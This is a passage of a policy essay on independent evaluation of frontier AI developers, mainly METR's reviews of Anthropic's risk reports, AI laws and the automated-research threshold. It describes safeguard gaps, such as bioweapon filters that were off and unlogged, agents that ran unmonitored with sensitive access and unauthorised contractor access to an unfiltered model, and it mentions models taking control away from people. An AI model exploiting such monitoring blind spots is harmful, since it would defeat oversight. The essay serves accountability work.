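Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was correct or complete. Still, the internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

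Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and METR reports only minor changes in response to the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because they would not have seen a blocked review.

### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

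METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up its veto. Anthropic can still demand redactions in categories that the two agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legal advice and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

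Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed the arrangement. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot send its examiner away. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for accountants.

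The October terms answer part of this criticism, since a company that has promised not to veto a report will find it embarrassing to do so later, but the access is still a favour. METR's published record is mixed on the charge that it is too friendly. It held back some unflattering claims in the pilot, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

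Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. A rule against financial dependence would not exclude Accenture, which is large enough not to depend on Anthropic but has a commercial partnership with it and so would profit from its success.

### What government institutes may test

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release under agreements with developers. These agreements can give them access that ordinary customers can't get. For its escape tests, for example, AISI had a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards. But the developer decides which model to hand over, when and for how long, and the published results may not name the developer, as happened with one in the same tests.

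In the summer of 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that it is not releasing the document. If an American agency announces that a model has passed, the public will not know what the evaluation required. In a separate agreement with the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves them free to choose the evaluator.

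The European Commission has stronger powers on paper under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for the source code or for access through the developer's programming interface. This power to evaluate the model is the closest equivalent to a vehicle authority's right to test a car.

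### What the law requires

Williams and Freund point out that AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to, and that later laws built on these frameworks. Most of these laws therefore require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

| Law | In force | What a large developer must do | Must it prove that its model is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | In part: it must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable |
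| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report such incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Meet similar duties and have an independent audit every year | No, but an outsider must check it |

The EU code of practice is the only one of these texts that puts something like a drug maker's burden of proof on the developer. Before selling a model that could pose large-scale risks, a company that has signed the code must set criteria for acceptable risk, show that the model meets them with a margin for error, and send its reasoning to the AI Office. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find a qualified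 evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The burden on AI developers is lighter than it looks because they write their own criteria. The FDA told makers of diabetes drugs that the upper bound had to be below 1.3. Under the code, AI developers choose their own limit and defend it, and they can sell a model without the AI Office's approval.

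California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It does not have to show that its model lacks any particular capability. One provision directly addresses claims of absence by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly believes the results of weak tests is unlikely to be penalised.

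New York has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required such audits, in 2024. Gujarat's experience suggests that the value of the Illinois audits will depend on who picks the auditors and whether anyone repeats a sample of their work.

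A law that holds a company to its own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents for SB 53 and similar laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, calls the compliance framework weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Whatever the motive, the promises the public reads may be stricter than those a court could enforce.

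The state laws may not last either. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of them. Mowshowitz considers it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August report contains a good example of what a review of documents can miss. Since May 2025, the company has protected its most capable models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open conversations with the models, produced roughly 133 million exchanges on these platforms.

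Outside vendors hired and vetted the people who tested the models for dangerous answers, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a malicious person with modest skills. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got one of these jobs.

The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so no alarm could reveal the problem.

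Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and rated the risk very low. The report did not treat the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. A reviewer who read the full, unredacted report would have found a sound description of filters that worked on the products it covered. Anthropic has since corrected the February rating to low.

An inspector with access to the systems could have found the gap in at least two ways. The first was to test every route to the model, including a contractor's account, with a request that the filters should block. The second was to compare the number of exchanges the filters processed with the number the models answered. A difference of 133 million would have been hard to overlook. Neither check takes deep expertise in AI, but both require someone to think of routes that the company left off its list.

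After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety exercises, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

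That is also an absence claim, and its weak point is the search's sensitivity, which depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. The safety exercises could serve as a positive control, because the testers were asking for harmful material on purpose. Anthropic could count those conversations and publish the share that the search flagged. The sample of 30 is also small. If staff drew it from the 378 flagged exercises, finding no misuse in it would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 of the 378 being misuse disguised as an exercise.

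Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms only because an outsider reported it. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, running without its biological filters. Anthropic blocked this access the day it learned of it.

Other developers may have similar gaps. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written papers with OpenAI and Anthropic staff, say that companies have often not deployed their safeguards internally. Outsiders can't tell how often, because no other developer has published anything comparable. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further incidents from Anthropic's own report, such as agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and notes that Anthropic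 did not have to reveal such incidents. A company that never looks for gaps, or finds them and keeps quiet, appears safer than one that reports them, an advantage that compulsory inspection would remove.

As of mid-August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the misalignment section and gave it access to internal messages and code. In 24 minutes, the model found one part more reassuring than the evidence supported. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents, which could have been described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A fast review is useful, but a model that may share the faults under review cannot replace an independent reviewer.

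### Secrecy, security and cost

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Drug regulation works partly this way, since the FDA sees commercial secrets that it never releases.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this may work less well for AI, because companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An FDA reviewer applies a public rule, so outsiders know what a pass means even when the data are secret. An AI evaluator relies instead on personal judgement, and if the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot learn from the case or develop a better rule.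 Cotra therefore wants as much of the evidence as possible to be public.

The strength of this objection depends on the claim. A trustworthy inspector can confirm whether filters run on every route without publishing anything sensitive, because that is a question of fact. Judging whether a model is misaligned takes interpretation, so the public needs to see the reasoning, which can conflict with protecting sensitive information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

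Deeper access also gives thieves another target. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Having evaluators work on a developer's premises and computers reduces this danger because the material never leaves, but it also means the company owns the equipment its auditors use.

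Skilled people are scarcer than money. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that access is of little use without expertise and repeatable methods. Reproducing a result may also require the model's weights. Six people cannot examine everything a large developer does, and other developers would need their own teams.

Developers could pay a fixed levy and a public body could assign the evaluators, which would copy the features that worked in Gujarat. Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations are qualified, and some of those have commercial ties to the developers. A government could start by paying the evaluators itself and removing the developer's right to dismiss them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including who should fund them.

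Back-checks are easier to introduce and can be inexpensive. Suppose a developer reports the results of several thousand test runs, and 5% of the records are wrong or come from runs that should have been counted differently. An auditor who picks 59 records at random and compares each with the original log has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 10% are wrong, 29 records are enough. The auditor has to draw the sample after the developer has handed in the results, and from a list of all the runs, including those the developer left out.

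## One absence claim followed through: automated AI research at Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, in which it rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this absence claim in the spring and spent much of the autumn inside the company examining the evidence for the claim that succeeded it. By 10 November, Anthropic had declared that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A reviewer can check the February claim for each of the five things an absence claim has to state, in order.

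### The property: what Opus 4.6 supposedly could not do

Anthropic had three fears about models that do most of the research. One country or group could gain a sudden technological lead over the rest. Models with dangerous goals could use new technology to take control away from people. And AI that improves AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company considered such outcomes plausible once a model could automate nearly everything human researchers do.

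Its argument that Opus 4.6 was far from this point had four steps:

1. The model could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model could not automate research on weapons, energy or robotics either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

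The move from the first step to the second is sound. A model that cannot do the most junior job in a department cannot do all the jobs, and the junior job should be automated first, which gives the company a buffer. METR thought the third step was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields.

The fourth step was the weak one because the argument dealt only with full automation, while Anthropic's threshold covered models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. METR gave the counterexample of AI doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. Progress could then become enormously faster without full automation. The buffer disappears here too, because a tool can speed up everyone in a department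 without being able to replace anyone.

### The margin: how fast is "dramatic"?

In February "dramatically" had no number. By July 2026 it did, and Anthropic listed the updated threshold among the policy changes in its August report. Under Anthropic's July policy, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost;
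- the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The earlier rate is the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and research methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, methods must improve 27-fold (81/3), which is three normal years of improvement (3³) in one.

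Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently of its assessment, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. The pace of new methods then rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour. Combined with the policy's example, this gives:

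overall pace = (1 + √labour speed-up)/2

| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Methods improve faster by | Overall progress is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The staff Anthropic surveyed for the February report put their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. On this model, doubling productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth, so the survey was consistent with the claim. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. By October, informal staff polls gave a factor of about 12. Such polls are weak evidence, and the model leaves out that good ideas get harder to find, which Cotra expects to raise the necessary speed-up. But the model does show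 why a company can't infer its rate of progress from how productive its employees feel.

### The confidence: one failed test and sixteen opinions

Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence in February:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from a public test | Solved 21 on average |
| Internal tasks in improving machine-learning code | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
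| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, above the mark of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" thought the model met the threshold |
| Trend in the capabilities of successive models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

Only the third row has a stated threshold. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was equal to an entry-level researcher, but the model scored above that, so this test could no longer rule it out. Anthropic reported the result and conceded that its conclusion was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. It then had to rely mostly on the survey.

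The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. So even if every employee answered "unlikely", they could all have thought the chance was almost 50%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

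Five of the sixteen gave a higher answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. But even if everyone behaves well, correcting only the people who rated the model highly will leave the result too low if others misread the question and underrated the model.

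One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the threshold had not been met, although the accurate result was fifteen answers and one blank. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

A larger survey would have fixed only part of this. The sixteen respondents were colleagues judging the same model, so their answers did not amount to sixteen independent trials. METR's experience with randomised trials of AI and productivity had also made it doubt that people judge such effects well.

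The reasons staff gave were better evidence than their votes. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task, had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities, and was poor at revising a plan in response to new information. A reviewer can look for these specific weaknesses in records of the model's work and check whether the next model still has them.

### The test conditions: why a saturated test cannot support the claim

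Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines a test as saturated when models score close to 100%. In February, most tasks in one internal suite were already saturated. By August, when Anthropic published its second Risk Report, its best task tests were saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the document.

An inability argument depends on the model failing a test. Suppose a model able to automate research would score below some mark only 5% of the time, while one far from able to do so would score below it 95% of the time. A low score then divides the odds that the model is capable by 19. Now suppose models improve, and get near-perfect scores 99% of the time if they can automate research and 95% of the time if they still cannot. A near-perfect score multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. The reviewer learns almost nothing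 from it, because a model can solve short tasks with clear answers without being able to run a research programme. This is a problem for the developer, which has to support its claim that the model cannot automate research.

Once models saturate a test, the developer needs harder tasks. Repeating the test or comparing scores more finely doesn't help, because two models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly in ability if no task is hard enough to separate them. Models soon saturate the harder tests too. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours two years later. Task length therefore grew by a factor of 180, doubling every 3.2 months. At this rate, models would saturate a test in a little over six months even if its longest tasks were four times as long as those a current model can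 complete.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on the document carried by the trading platform Webull, Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and AI had made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The news report adds that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic still held that its models did not meet the threshold.

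### Who checked: METR's two reviews of the February claim

METR began its formal review on 6 March and sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The original assessed the February report as written. The updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, mainly to the miscounted survey answer, which METR had treated as a significant fault in how the report presented its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

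Both versions concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low and that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that. If METR had seen only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

METR counted Anthropic's non-public material as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. This material included the survey questions, an internal review, results from monitoring for acceleration, scores on a broad index of capabilities and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made. METR also found Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and monitoring generally consistent with it. But METR still needed evidence from outside the company to settle the matter. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a dangerous field.

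Anthropic could not have had those months of experience in February. Public use is also an imperfect check on this danger, because a developer can use a model to speed up its own research before anyone outside has access to it. The reviews covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR noted that they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic already had.

### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to a threshold met

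METR's next review was much closer. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also read the private version of the August report.

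The two versions differed on the decisive number, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In public, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

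The public statement was defensible as a best guess but failed as an absence claim, because Anthropic itself thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

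| Basis | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

With a margin of 2, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 settles nothing, whichever side has the burden of proof.

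The estimate depends on the choice of tasks, baseline period and models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later pace look better than it was, and the policy's comparison is with the fastest sustained period, not an average one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's documents had put the factor at 1.5 or more in September and later at about 1.7, and it reached 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models.

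METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The main estimate put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, so on that guess AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. That is less than double, but the policy requires only that automation plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded it.

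Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

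The policy allows this because it counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Anthropic could have pointed to the lower half of METR's interval and waited. It deserves credit for not doing so, although a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose early. The policy's wording also means that to claim the threshold is not met, Anthropic has to show that it neither sees nor expects a doubling, and no test of a current model can show that it doesn't expect one.

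### Was the February claim wrong?

The claim was almost certainly right about Opus 4.6 itself. In October, when much stronger models were in use, METR found that AI was still mainly helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. If those models had not taken over Anthropic's research, Opus 4.6 could not have done so in February.

But Anthropic had not shown this when it published the claim. Its one test with a pass mark could no longer rule the ability out, and its survey could not distinguish a negligible chance from a large one. Anthropic also concluded that its models did not "dramatically accelerate" research, based mainly on a trend in which it had little confidence.

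That trend now looks wrong, because METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, four months before the report. The faster pace would have been hard to see at the time. If an index normally rises by 12 points a year, it rises by 4 points in four months at the old pace and by 8 at double the pace, and a single unusually good model could account for the difference. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been right that it was below the threshold even if it was wrong about the trend.

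To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the failed test and its low confidence in the trend, gave METR material that it could have kept, and promised fuller reports if it became less sure of the model's limits. The case for secrecy is also stronger here than for most absence claims. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the danger is faster AI research, publishing the methods would add to it. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it hardly justifies claiming "not yet by a factor of 2" when the private estimate ranged from below 2 to above it.

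### How long such a claim should last

The February survey asked about the next three months, so its answers covered the period up to late May at the latest. Anthropic did not replace the claim until August. The public learned only in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, about sixteen weeks after the date to which that finding applies. At twice the old pace, progress that once took more than seven months takes sixteen weeks.

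A developer can work out an expiry date in advance. It needs a cautious estimate of the distance to the threshold, measured in time at the old pace, and the fastest pace that the data leave plausible:

life of the claim = shortest plausible distance/fastest plausible pace

Suppose the evidence shows that a model is at least 26 weeks of ordinary progress short of the threshold, and an outside review takes seven weeks, as METR's did in the spring.

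| Pace relative to before | Life of the claim | Left after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 1.9 | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2.8 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

The last row is the one to use, because a claim still in force after its evidence is out of date is a false certification. Anthropic's reports appear every three to six months, and in this example even three months is too long. If the pace is itself increasing, nine weeks is also too long.

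An expiry date alone is not enough, because progress jumps when a new model arrives. The claim about Opus 4.6 can remain valid after its successors are released, because the model's weights stay the same and only the tools around it improve. A claim about the risk from a company's research has to lapse as soon as staff start using a more capable model, possibly long before customers see it. It should also lapse when a test score passes the threshold meant to rule out the ability. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs, such as how efficiently it turns computing power into better models and how much it spends on inputs to research.

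METR's autumn assessment took eleven weeks, but the claim in the example would last only nine. Evaluators who start work only when the developer publishes such a short-lived claim will finish after it has expired.
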